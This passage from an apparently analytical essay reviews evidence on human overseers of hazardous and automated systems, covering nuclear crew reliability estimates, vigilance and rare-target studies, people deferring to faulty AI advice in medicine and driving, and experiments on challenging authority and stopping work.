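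Many of the other methods were also too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Even with the highest and lowest prediction for each task excluded, the methods' predictions differed by a factor of about 100 on average for the burst tube, and by about ten for the second accident, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. No method was consistently cautious, so a company can't choose one that will always err on the safe side.

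Some of the disagreement came from how the analysts classified tasks. Of the two teams that used SPAR-H, one treated most tasks as pure action, with a base error probability of 0.001. For the second accident, the other team included a diagnosis in every task, which adds 0.01, so its starting figure was about 11 times as high before any adjustment for stress or time.

Taken together, the predictions separated the hard tasks from the easy ones reasonably well, and most of the predictions for the hardest task in the second accident were above 0.1. But small failure probabilities are hard to check with so few crews. If none of 14 crews fails, then by the study's calculation the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. A test of this size would probably not reveal a tenfold error, in either direction, in THERP's estimate of 0.001 at 30 minutes.

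The study also challenged the dependence formulas, this time by suggesting that they can overstate the chance of a repeated failure. In the second accident, seven of ten crews missed a deadline for starting emergency cooling. Most analysts expected a crew that had failed once to be likely to fail again, and one put the probability at 0.312. All seven crews started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. This is suggestive, not decisive, because all seven would still succeed about 7% of the time if the failure rate were 0.312. There were also good reasons for the recovery, none of which apply when two people look at the same misleading gauge at the same moment. The crews had 25 more minutes, a competing job had gone away, and the faulty gauges now showed suspiciously flat lines.

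The NRC accepts that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is occasionally large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions. It has since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS, partly to reduce differences between analysts' results. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes one version.

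### Where authority enters the calculation

Authority is not one of SPAR-H's eight factors. An analyst could count a reluctant supervisor under "work processes", but the worst rating there only doubles the chance of a failed diagnosis, while missing or misleading instruments multiply it by 50. The Halden study scored crews on leadership and teamwork and found that these mattered. It also found that many methods assume a typical crew and don't explicitly consider how crews differ.

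The missed cooling deadline shows what such a model can leave out. The procedure told crews to start "bleed and feed" once the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In bleed and feed, crews open relief valves and pump water through the reactor to cool it directly. The experimenters had made two of the three gauges read too high, so the gauges would never show that the starting condition had been met. Crews had to work out that the readings were wrong and start anyway.

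In one crew, the reactor operator worked out the problem and persuaded the shift supervisor to start cooling with 3% of the water left in the generators. In another, the operators suspected the gauges but the supervisor disagreed, and cooling began seven minutes after the generators were empty. The supervisor's response was an important difference between the crews, though the successful crew had also drained its generators more slowly and so had more time.

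Five of the seven crews that missed the deadline never identified the false readings. In a sixth, the supervisor knew the readings were suspect, but the crew kept working to restore the normal water supply. Better instruments would probably have helped more of these crews than a rule letting operators overrule the supervisor, so it would be wrong to treat authority as the main problem.

Still, an analyst could include authority without much difficulty. Suppose a crew diagnoses the danger in time 99% of the time, but the supervisor refuses or can't be reached in 20% of those cases. Even if the crew always carries out the action correctly, the safeguard works only 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 79% of the time. Leaving the supervisor out of the model would give a failure rate of 1% instead of 21%. The 20% is invented, and the real figure is harder to find. Researchers could estimate it by recording, over many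 simulator runs, how often an operator raises a correct concern and what the supervisor does next. The cooling test provides two clear cases, one on each side.

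## Experiments on watching and taking over

In the Halden cooling test, one crew acted late partly because its supervisor disagreed with the operators. Most experiments on watching avoid this problem by letting participants press the button, overrule the computer or grab the steering wheel without asking anyone. A lack of authority therefore can't explain their failures, so these experiments test readiness almost on its own.

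### The clock test

During the Second World War, trained British radar operators on patrol aircraft kept missing German submarines, and missed more as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed to imitate a radar screen. A clock-like hand moved round a white background in regular steps, and participants had to report the occasional double jump. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, people usually watched for two hours. The hand moved once a second and made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, so roughly one step in 150 was a signal.

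In the results Mackworth published in 1948, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more gradually, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. At least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

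Control rooms are more complicated than a clock, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the decline in performance larger or smaller. In one experiment that the National Academies Press chapter describes, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between six and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. Training may explain some of the difference. When people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, their performance held steady throughout the session.

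An operator whose performance never declines can still be a poor safeguard. If someone misses 20% of signals in both the first minute and the last, there is no decline for a rest break to reverse.

### Failing to see and failing to report

A watcher who misses a signal may not have seen it, or may have seen something and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these cases by assuming that signals and harmless events produce overlapping bell curves of evidence, and that the watcher reports anything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. A watcher with a higher threshold is more cautious about reporting.

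Suppose a watcher starts with a *d′* of 2 and a threshold halfway between the curves. Three different changes would produce the same fall in detection:

| What happens during the watch | Signals reported | Harmless events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% |
| The threshold rises by half a standard deviation | 69% | 7% |
| *d′* falls to 1, with the threshold still halfway | 69% | 31% |
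| The watcher looks away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

A researcher who counts only missed signals can't tell whether a watcher's sensitivity has dropped or the watcher was looking away, and these problems call for different remedies. A clearer display might help a watcher whose sensitivity has dropped, but it wouldn't help one who isn't looking at it.

*The vigilance decrement* traces the argument over caution and sensitivity back to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became more cautious, while Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. The National Academies Press chapter mostly supports the caution explanation and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and a fast pace. Hemmerich and colleagues review more recent work that points to both caution and lapses of attention. Two of the three studies they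 cite on this question found no reliable contribution from sensitivity.

If caution is a large part of the problem, authority and readiness are harder to separate than they seem. When an operator lets a doubtful reading pass for fear of being blamed for a needless shutdown, an investigator might later record it as inattention. The laboratory watchers had no boss to fear, but many still grew cautious, probably because they learned how rare signals were.

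### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of those people had noticed the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. In their 2007 experiment, 20 young adults looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them had an extra key for correcting their previous answer:

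| Pictures containing a tool | Misses without the key | Misses with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

About two-thirds of the misses at the lowest rate disappeared when people could take back an answer. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect in a search that people can correct, which goes a bit too far. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people in each group the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real difference of that size. Even so, screeners should have a way to get a bag back if they realise a second too late that it had a knife in it.

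Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explained much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether rarity also matters in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

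All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible, at least to someone who was expecting them. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists in the second session knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that doctors should, if anything, be more motivated when they think the patient is real.

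Not all of these misses were necessarily careless. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance. If the same rates held for 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, radiologists reading as they did in the laboratory would find about five more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women. Real screening would produce different numbers because the researchers chose the test cases, but finding more cancers would still mean recalling more healthy women.

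Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed the misses to drifting attention. Others have had little success in eliminating the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as stubborn and notes that it occurs among airport screeners and drivers as well as radiologists.

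### Watching a machine that is usually right

Nobody in those experiments was supervising a machine. Doing so adds another reason to stop looking, because the machine is already looking.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the alternating one.

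The constant group included people whose system was consistently poor, so good automation doesn't fully explain the complacency. A machine that behaves the same way all the time may be enough to cause it. When monitoring was the only task, complacency vanished and people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This suggests that participants were shifting their attention to whichever task seemed to need it, which is sensible until the automation fails. It also fits the NRC's advice that a person with an emergency action to perform shouldn't be fighting the fire as well.

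Professionals also make errors when automation fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* summarises older simulator studies in which airline-style automation missed problems or gave faulty prompts. Professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the fault.

Radiologists can be just as easy to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

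| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was good, experience made almost no difference. A hospital that checked its readers only when the AI was right therefore couldn't tell which of them would catch its mistakes. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm, because it compares bad advice with good advice, and the fairer comparison is with no advice. The 30% error rate was also much higher than anyone would accept from a real product, but a higher error rate should make people more suspicious, so it doesn't obviously exaggerate the problem.

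### The heart-sound trial

Dratsch's imaginary AI made occasional mistakes, whereas Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested an AI that stopped working altogether. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

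The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing would have scored about 50%, and doing the opposite of what the AI recommended would have scored 100%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported a decline.

A physician who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on about three cases in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the fourth. The AI's early decline would be hard to spot in so few cases, but a physician could reasonably notice disagreeing with it eight times out of ten. The last block also contained another clue, because the researchers had paired each sound with the picture of a different recording.

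Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a popular remedy known as cognitive forcing. It didn't help, and in the last block their final answers were 52% correct, against 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's advice at the start. Cognitive forcing should work if people go wrong because seeing the AI's answer first influences their own. But these physicians' unaided answers had not become significantly worse over the trial. They lost accuracy afterwards, when they changed correct answers to match an AI that was always wrong.

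Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the expected effect of order: clinicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming a view. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding, since a language model that explains itself is quite different from a label reading "normal" or "abnormal". But a hospital shouldn't assume that clinicians who form an independent opinion first will keep it after seeing the AI's suggestion.

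Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which dropped only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. This explanation seems plausible, but the trial wasn't designed to test it.

Someone who has just read that a machine is right 96% of the time has good reason to assume they are wrong when they disagree with it. The false figure accounted for much of the problem here, and a hospital could avoid that part by telling physicians how the system is performing now, not how it performed in validation.

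The trial also offers rough evidence on whether a weak overseer is better than none. Alone, the AI would have scored 90% in the first block and 0% in the last. With a physician making the final decision, the scores were 81% and 58%. The physicians therefore lowered accuracy by about nine points when the AI worked and raised it by 58 when it failed completely. On those figures, adding a physician raises overall accuracy only if the AI is completely broken more than about 13% of the time. This calculation treats a missed murmur and a false alarm as equally bad, which cardiologists would not do. Physician oversight was still useful when the AI failed completely, but once the AI began to fail, physicians working alone did better than physicians working with it.

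Real malfunctions will often be slower or patchier than this one. A physician with a patient in the room has more information than a recording provides, but the physicians in the trial had quiet surroundings, good headphones and unlimited replays.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

A driver may have only three seconds to react. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, the car did nothing to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it.

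Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed the same 76 drives and explain the set-up in more detail. Each driver supervised what looked like a self-driving Volvo for 30 minutes, while a safety driver in the back seat actually drove it. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The obstacle, a garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view about 11 seconds ahead, then the car in front hid it again. With about three seconds left, the car in front swerved out of the lane. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

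The researchers had told every driver that the system had limits and that they might need to intervene, and 60 of the 76 had received classroom training. Drivers who looked away for too long got reminders. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and they crashed at about the same rate as the rest. Some of the others hit the obstacle without touching the wheel.

Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Knowing the rule in a classroom evidently didn't stop them from believing, half an hour into a perfect drive, that the car had seen the bag too. In terms of the time budget, they had detected the obstacle but used up the remaining seconds on diagnosis, because they had to recognize that the car wasn't acting.

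Calling these drivers "attentive" slightly overstates how well they watched the road. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to it during the preceding half-hour, even though they looked at the obstacle at the last moment. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but they gave that rating after the event, and a crash may change what people remember believing. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate in this situation could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

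### Takeover after a warning

Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that no drivers crashed when an automated car prompted them to take over before the same kind of event. These drivers didn't have to supervise the car until the prompt. They were arguably less attentive than the drivers who hit the bag, but they knew who was responsible for steering.

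This counts against the view that a more engaged overseer is always safer. It also shows why it matters whether a system is meant to need supervision. A car that usually copes but gives no warning when it can't requires a skill that people lack. If the car recognises its own limits and gives enough notice, it needs only a competent driver. But it then has to detect in advance that it is about to fail, and it can't warn the driver about a garbage bag that its sensors don't detect.

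Researchers have pooled many studies of how long drivers take to resume control, but Pipkorn argues that a single response time leaves out too much. For up to 15 seconds after the request, drivers in the experiments on public roads looked at the road less than they would in manual driving, partly because they were looking at the instruments. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 290 metres in that time. Timing drivers only until they switch off the automation would not record any of this difference in where they look. The average response time is also the wrong basis for a time budget, which has to allow for slow drivers.

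Pipkorn's track and road experiments didn't reproduce the severe delays after automated driving that researchers had seen in simulators. She attributes this to differences in the test environments and in the assumptions about what the car could do. Simulators may well exaggerate the delays, since people know they can't get hurt and the motion cues are poor or missing. But in a newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers still made their first evasive move later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the car's steering than when they steered themselves.

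### Skill loss

These experiments don't show that people forget how to drive or read a scan, because an afternoon in a laboratory is too short for skills to fade. Testing Bainbridge's prediction that unused skills fade requires studies that last months or years.

Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* as evidence that relying on AI may erode diagnostic skill. The study examined colonoscopists at several centres after they had been exposed to AI. It was observational, so doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. If doctors perform worse unaided after the AI arrives, they may have lost skill, but they may also be seeing different patients, doing more procedures in a day or saving the difficult cases for the AI. A stronger test would assign AI to some doctors at random, then take it away from everyone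 for a week and compare how the two groups perform.

Dratsch's results suggest how much could be lost if skill does fade. Very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Experience isn't the same as recent practice, so a veteran who has relied on AI for five years wouldn't necessarily fall to a beginner's level. But the radiologists best able to catch a faulty AI learned without it, and hospitals may find them hard to replace.

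### From the laboratory to a real watch

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of experiments that varied how much of a person's task a machine took over. They found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at handling failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the pattern does not appear when professional operators work in realistic settings. The objection is serious because a student who learned a simulated task an hour ago has little to fall back on when the automation stops, while a licensed operator has colleagues, procedures and years of training. Pipkorn's failure to reproduce the simulator results on a real track also supports it.

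The experiments in which pilots, radiologists and physicians followed bad advice show that professionals miss a machine's errors, but they don't refute Jamieson and Skraaning. To show the trade-off, researchers would have to give similar professionals different amounts of automation and then make it fail, and most of these studies never varied the amount. The Halden crews' failures at some tasks don't show the trade-off either.

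However, studies of professionals tend to be small because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. Suppose that more automation cuts the share of crews that handle a failure well from 90% to 70%. With ten crews in each group, the expected result is nine successes against seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Not finding the trade-off among professionals is therefore weaker evidence against it than it sounds, unless the study was large enough to detect it. The trade-off is so far well supported for novices but unproven for experts.

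The other large difference between laboratory experiments and real monitoring is that real failures are much rarer. Mackworth's participants saw about 24 signals an hour. The heart-sound AI gave 20 wrong answers in 40 cases, and the Volvo failed within half an hour. A pipeline controller might wait years for a serious leak. Experimenters can't pay people to watch for that long, so they present failures close together, and the results on rare targets suggest that people would do worse in real monitoring. Years of flawless service would presumably also build more trust than ten correct mammogram readings did.

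Other differences work in the overseer's favour. Real control rooms have alarms, and operators can usually ask a colleague for a second look. They also have something to lose. The overall balance is hard to judge and probably varies from job to job.

Experiments are much better at comparing conditions than at supplying failure rates. The driving experiments give good reason to prefer a car that warns its driver over one that fails silently. But the 28% figure comes from one stretch of Swedish test track, so it gives little reason to think that 28% of drivers would hit a garbage bag on a motorway, and it is a poor basis for a reliability calculation.

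The mammogram study comes closest to real monitoring work, because the radiologists were doing their ordinary jobs and didn't know which cases were tests. They missed 30% of the cancers, the same share of targets that Wolfe's volunteers missed when targets were rare. The match is a coincidence, since a tumour is harder to see than most things in a suitcase. But even with years of training and real patients' names on the files, the radiologists missed cancers that they or their colleagues could find when they expected them.

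## Experiments and surveys on challenging and stopping

The radiologists in the mammogram study could report a tumour without contradicting anyone. Overseers often have to overrule a senior colleague or halt a job that other people want to finish, and many who see a danger do neither.

### An order by telephone

In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a man posing as a doctor telephoned 22 nurses at work, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, though the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose and hospital policy barred nurses from acting on such telephone orders. All but one set off to give the drug, which was a harmless sugar, before a researcher stepped in.

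Other nurses expected to behave quite differently. When Hofling's team described the same call to 12 of them, 10 said they would have refused. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, presents the experiment as a test of whether people obey harmful orders even without the forceful pressure of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that only about half of the 21 nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. The others failed at monitoring, and a clearer label might have helped them more than courage.

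A 1977 study by Rank and Jacobson got nearly the opposite result. Nurses were ordered to give too much Valium, a drug they knew well, and could talk to colleagues before acting. Only two of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards. Because the researchers changed both the drug and the chance to consult, it is unclear which mattered more. But both are fairly easy to provide. Asking a colleague at the next desk takes seconds, while the operator in the invented gas leak spent six minutes getting permission.

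### Trainees who see a senior make a mistake

Researchers now mostly study the problem in simulators. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested anaesthesia trainees whose supervisor ordered them to give blood to a patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most complied, and when the researchers had set up a less hierarchical team, most didn't question the order.

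A senior colleague's manner can greatly affect whether juniors challenge an instruction. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated keyhole operation after learning to burn tissue before cutting it. The surgeon told a randomly chosen half of them things like "Your opinion is important" and the rest things like "Do what I say." He later instructed everyone to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned him and didn't cut, compared with 8 of the other 27 (30%).

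*Power and conflict* (2015) describes a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. An actor playing a consultant anaesthetist was either strict or open with each of 34 trainees during an airway emergency, and made clearly wrong decisions that gave them four chances to object. The researchers scored each response on a scale from silence, through hints and questions, to taking over. Neither group challenged the consultant effectively. The trainees' median best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, a difference that could be due to chance.

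The two results are compatible. A trial with 34 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and this trial nearly detected one. The tasks also differed. The medical students were holding the instrument, so they could prevent the mistake by not moving their hands. The anaesthesia trainees had to change what somebody else was doing, which is harder and is what overseers usually have to do.

People sometimes stay quiet without obeying. The Human Diver's *Authority Gradient* (2016), a post on a diving-safety blog, quotes a German simulation study in which some conflicts could be settled without words. In those situations, 65% of participants acted silently and 35% voiced an opinion. A nurse who quietly fetches the right drug instead of the one ordered protects that patient, but the doctor may make the same mistake again.

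Trainees do sometimes speak up and prevent harm. *Poor resident-attending intraoperative communication may compromise patient safety* reports a survey at one teaching hospital, in which about three-quarters of 38 trainees and 23 senior surgeons could recall such a case. Challenges can therefore work, but trainees may still have stayed silent many times for each success recalled.

All of these simulations also make the senior wrong, so they don't measure how often juniors interrupt a senior who is right, which is the equivalent of a false alarm. A needless question does little harm in most settings, so more challenges are probably worth having, but it might do harm when a surgeon is trying to stop a haemorrhage.

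### Teaching people to challenge

A script might help trainees who don't know how to object. Under the "two-challenge rule", for example, people raise a concern, repeat it if they get no proper answer, and then take stronger action. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart found that teaching this rule improved how trainee doctors spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) found that anaesthesia trainees who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general teamwork training.

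Qualified doctors have been harder to change. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston took a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulation containing three problems to speak up about. Those who had already taken the workshop did no better on any of the three. When the researchers asked what had held people back, common answers included respect for the other person's experience, the repercussions they expected, and uncertainty about the problem, which a workshop on what to say would not resolve.

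The most informative trial may be *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, which followed respiratory therapy students at two Canadian schools. Each student walked in on an anaesthetist who was failing, for the third time, to get a breathing tube into a deteriorating patient. The anaesthetist ignored the student's first challenge, answered the second with "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here," and gave way only to a third. Of the 50 students, 37 challenged him a third time.

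The researchers had given some of the students an extra computer simulation in which they practised a script for raising concerns. It made no detectable difference, with 78% of them succeeding compared with 70% of the rest. But all the students had learned the script in class, so the trial tested only the extra practice and doesn't show that training is useless.

The difference between the schools was much larger. At one, 19 of 20 students succeeded, and at the other, 18 of 30. Successful students took an average of 70 seconds at the first school and 89 at the second, a delay that matters when a patient is short of oxygen. The researchers later learned that an instructor at the first school had made students practise challenges from the start of the course. They found no such instructor at the second. Students were not randomly assigned to schools, so this evidence is only suggestive, but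 it fits the view that people need months of practice at contradicting a superior rather than an afternoon.

About six months after the training, 34 of the students met a physician who broke sterile procedure three times, finally by taking an arterial line out of a garbage can and continuing with it. Only 19 successfully challenged him. Some of the others, busy with the ventilator, had looked straight at him while he did it but insisted afterwards that they hadn't noticed. An observer would probably have attributed their silence to deference, but assertiveness training wouldn't have helped them.

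### Silence in the cockpit

Airline crews have had such training for decades. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew, who said they had kept quiet on half the occasions when they had something to speak up about. First officers, who are second in command in the cockpit, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure, such as pressure to leave on time.

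Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, seem to have found the reverse. They examined cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, and in all but two, someone in the crew had raised a hazard. But crews may still have left many concerns unvoiced, because a flight offers many chances to speak. If five separate concerns come up and a crew voices each only half the time, it will voice at least one on 97% of flights.

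Noort and colleagues also counted any mention of a potential danger, no matter who made it or how late. On United Airlines 173, they counted the first officer's remark "We can't make anything", even though the engines were already running out of fuel. So the transcripts show that total silence is rare in accidents, but not that crews challenge their captains early or firmly enough.

In 33 of the accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns. Before Kalitta 808 stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were trying to spot a strobe light near the runway. Crews that listened badly also raised somewhat fewer hazards, although listening explained only about 4% of the variation in hazards raised. In another 82 accidents, colleagues responded well every time, but the aircraft was still lost or damaged. Sometimes the warning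 came too late and sometimes nothing could be done, so more assertive first officers wouldn't have saved those flights.

National culture also seems to affect whether junior crew speak up. Noort and colleagues used a national index of "power distance", which measures how far people accept inequalities of power. Junior crew spoke up less at airlines from countries that scored high. Captains at those airlines weren't clearly worse at listening, so juniors may stay silent partly because of how they expect a captain to react.

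### Crew resource management

Airlines introduced crew resource management (CRM) training from about 1981 to fix these problems. It teaches crews to share information and question one another, and captains to listen. The evidence that it works varies with the outcome measured.

There is good evidence that crew resource management training improves attitudes to teamwork. Salas, Burke, Bowers and Wilson reviewed 58 published evaluations in 2001 and found that people generally liked the training and left with better attitudes. But attitudes are the least demanding test, because most captains who have just taken a day's course on why they should listen will agree on a questionnaire that they should.

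Behaviour is harder to change, but the same review found that trained crews usually worked together better, mostly in simulators. O'Connor and colleagues' 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies found large effects on both attitudes and behaviour. Crews in such studies generally know that someone is assessing their teamwork, so they may work together better than they normally would.

The accident transcripts provide a useful check because they record crews who weren't performing for an assessor. Noort and colleagues found that listening improved after 1981, as CRM's supporters would hope, but that hazards took up a smaller share of the conversation. Both changes were concentrated in low power-distance countries. The share may have fallen because captains responded the first time and crews no longer had to repeat themselves. CRM may also have prevented the accidents in which speaking up would have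 helped, leaving a different mix of accidents in the later transcripts. The transcripts can't settle the matter, because they include no flights on which a challenge worked and everyone landed safely.

Nobody has shown directly that CRM reduces accidents, and doing so would be extremely hard. If one flight in a million ended in a serious accident and CRM prevented a third of these, a trial would need roughly 120 million flights in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is several years of the world's airline traffic. Flying has become much safer since 1981, but aircraft, simulators and warning systems also improved over that period. CRM is cheap enough that airlines are probably right to keep it without this proof, but a hospital or an AI company that copies it should not assume that it is known to prevent disasters.

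### Bystanders

People also hold back when there is no superior to fear. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One voice was a recording of someone who seemed to start having a seizure. Some students thought only they could hear it, while others thought one or four other people could too.

The last column of the table is calculated from their results, on the assumption that everyone listening behaves like the students in the experiment and decides independently.

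| People who could apparently hear | Students who went for help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one person would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each person became much less likely to act as the group grew, yet the victim's chance of getting help barely changed. The four extra bystanders did little good, but they didn't do the harm that Sagan feared from extra guards. However, the students couldn't see one another. In a shared control room, a calm colleague can persuade everyone else that nothing is wrong.

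Bystander intervention appears even more common in real emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) reviewed security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. Intervention became more likely as the number of bystanders rose. However, a slightly odd pressure reading is less noticeable and more ambiguous than a street fight, and stopping work because of it can cost the employer money.

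### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority is meant to address both hierarchy and hesitation by making stopping every worker's job. BSEE, the US offshore regulator, introduced it in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Under the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, workers have the responsibility as well as the authority to stop work, and they may decline a task. A danger is imminent if one could reasonably expect it to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

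Restarting work is harder than stopping it. According to OSHAcademy training material, work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed, and someone should then record the decision in writing. Aircraft carrier crews handle aborted landings similarly.

*Sounding off to stop the hurt* (Routh, 2016) describes a case where stopping work went as intended. A contractor's crew in West Texas was about to weld when they smelled gas, and monitors confirmed a leak three or four feet away. The plant's staff put a wet blanket over it and declared the job safe. Anthony Gonzales, the crew's superintendent, refused to let them work. He had an alarm to point to and a senior position, which many workers lack.

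Workers seem to step in less often than such policies assume. In a 2011 survey of more than 2,600 employees, Ragain and colleagues found that people intervened in about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. These interventions included quiet words with colleagues, so formal stoppages are presumably rarer. Noort and colleagues give a similar figure from earlier research, in which people typically voiced 44% of their safety concerns.

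Fear of retaliation is one deterrent to stopping work, and Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees reported this fear. The magazine advises employers to thank people who stop a job and to investigate the hazard afterwards. Some unions prefer to negotiate the stop-work process themselves. United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries* (2022) draws on a process that a local branch developed with managers at Shell's refinery in Norco, Louisiana.

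Fear may be only part of the explanation. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed how workers at a water utility decided whether to stop work. They note that employers have concentrated on assertiveness training and formal policies, although an earlier focus-group study found that these don't necessarily address the most common influences on such decisions. A count of formal stoppages would also miss crews that deal with a hazard by waiting for the rain to pass or fetching a different ladder.

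### Three ways to lack authority

When an operator sees a gas reading rise and leaves the valve open, an investigator may write "lack of authority" in the report. That can mean three different things:

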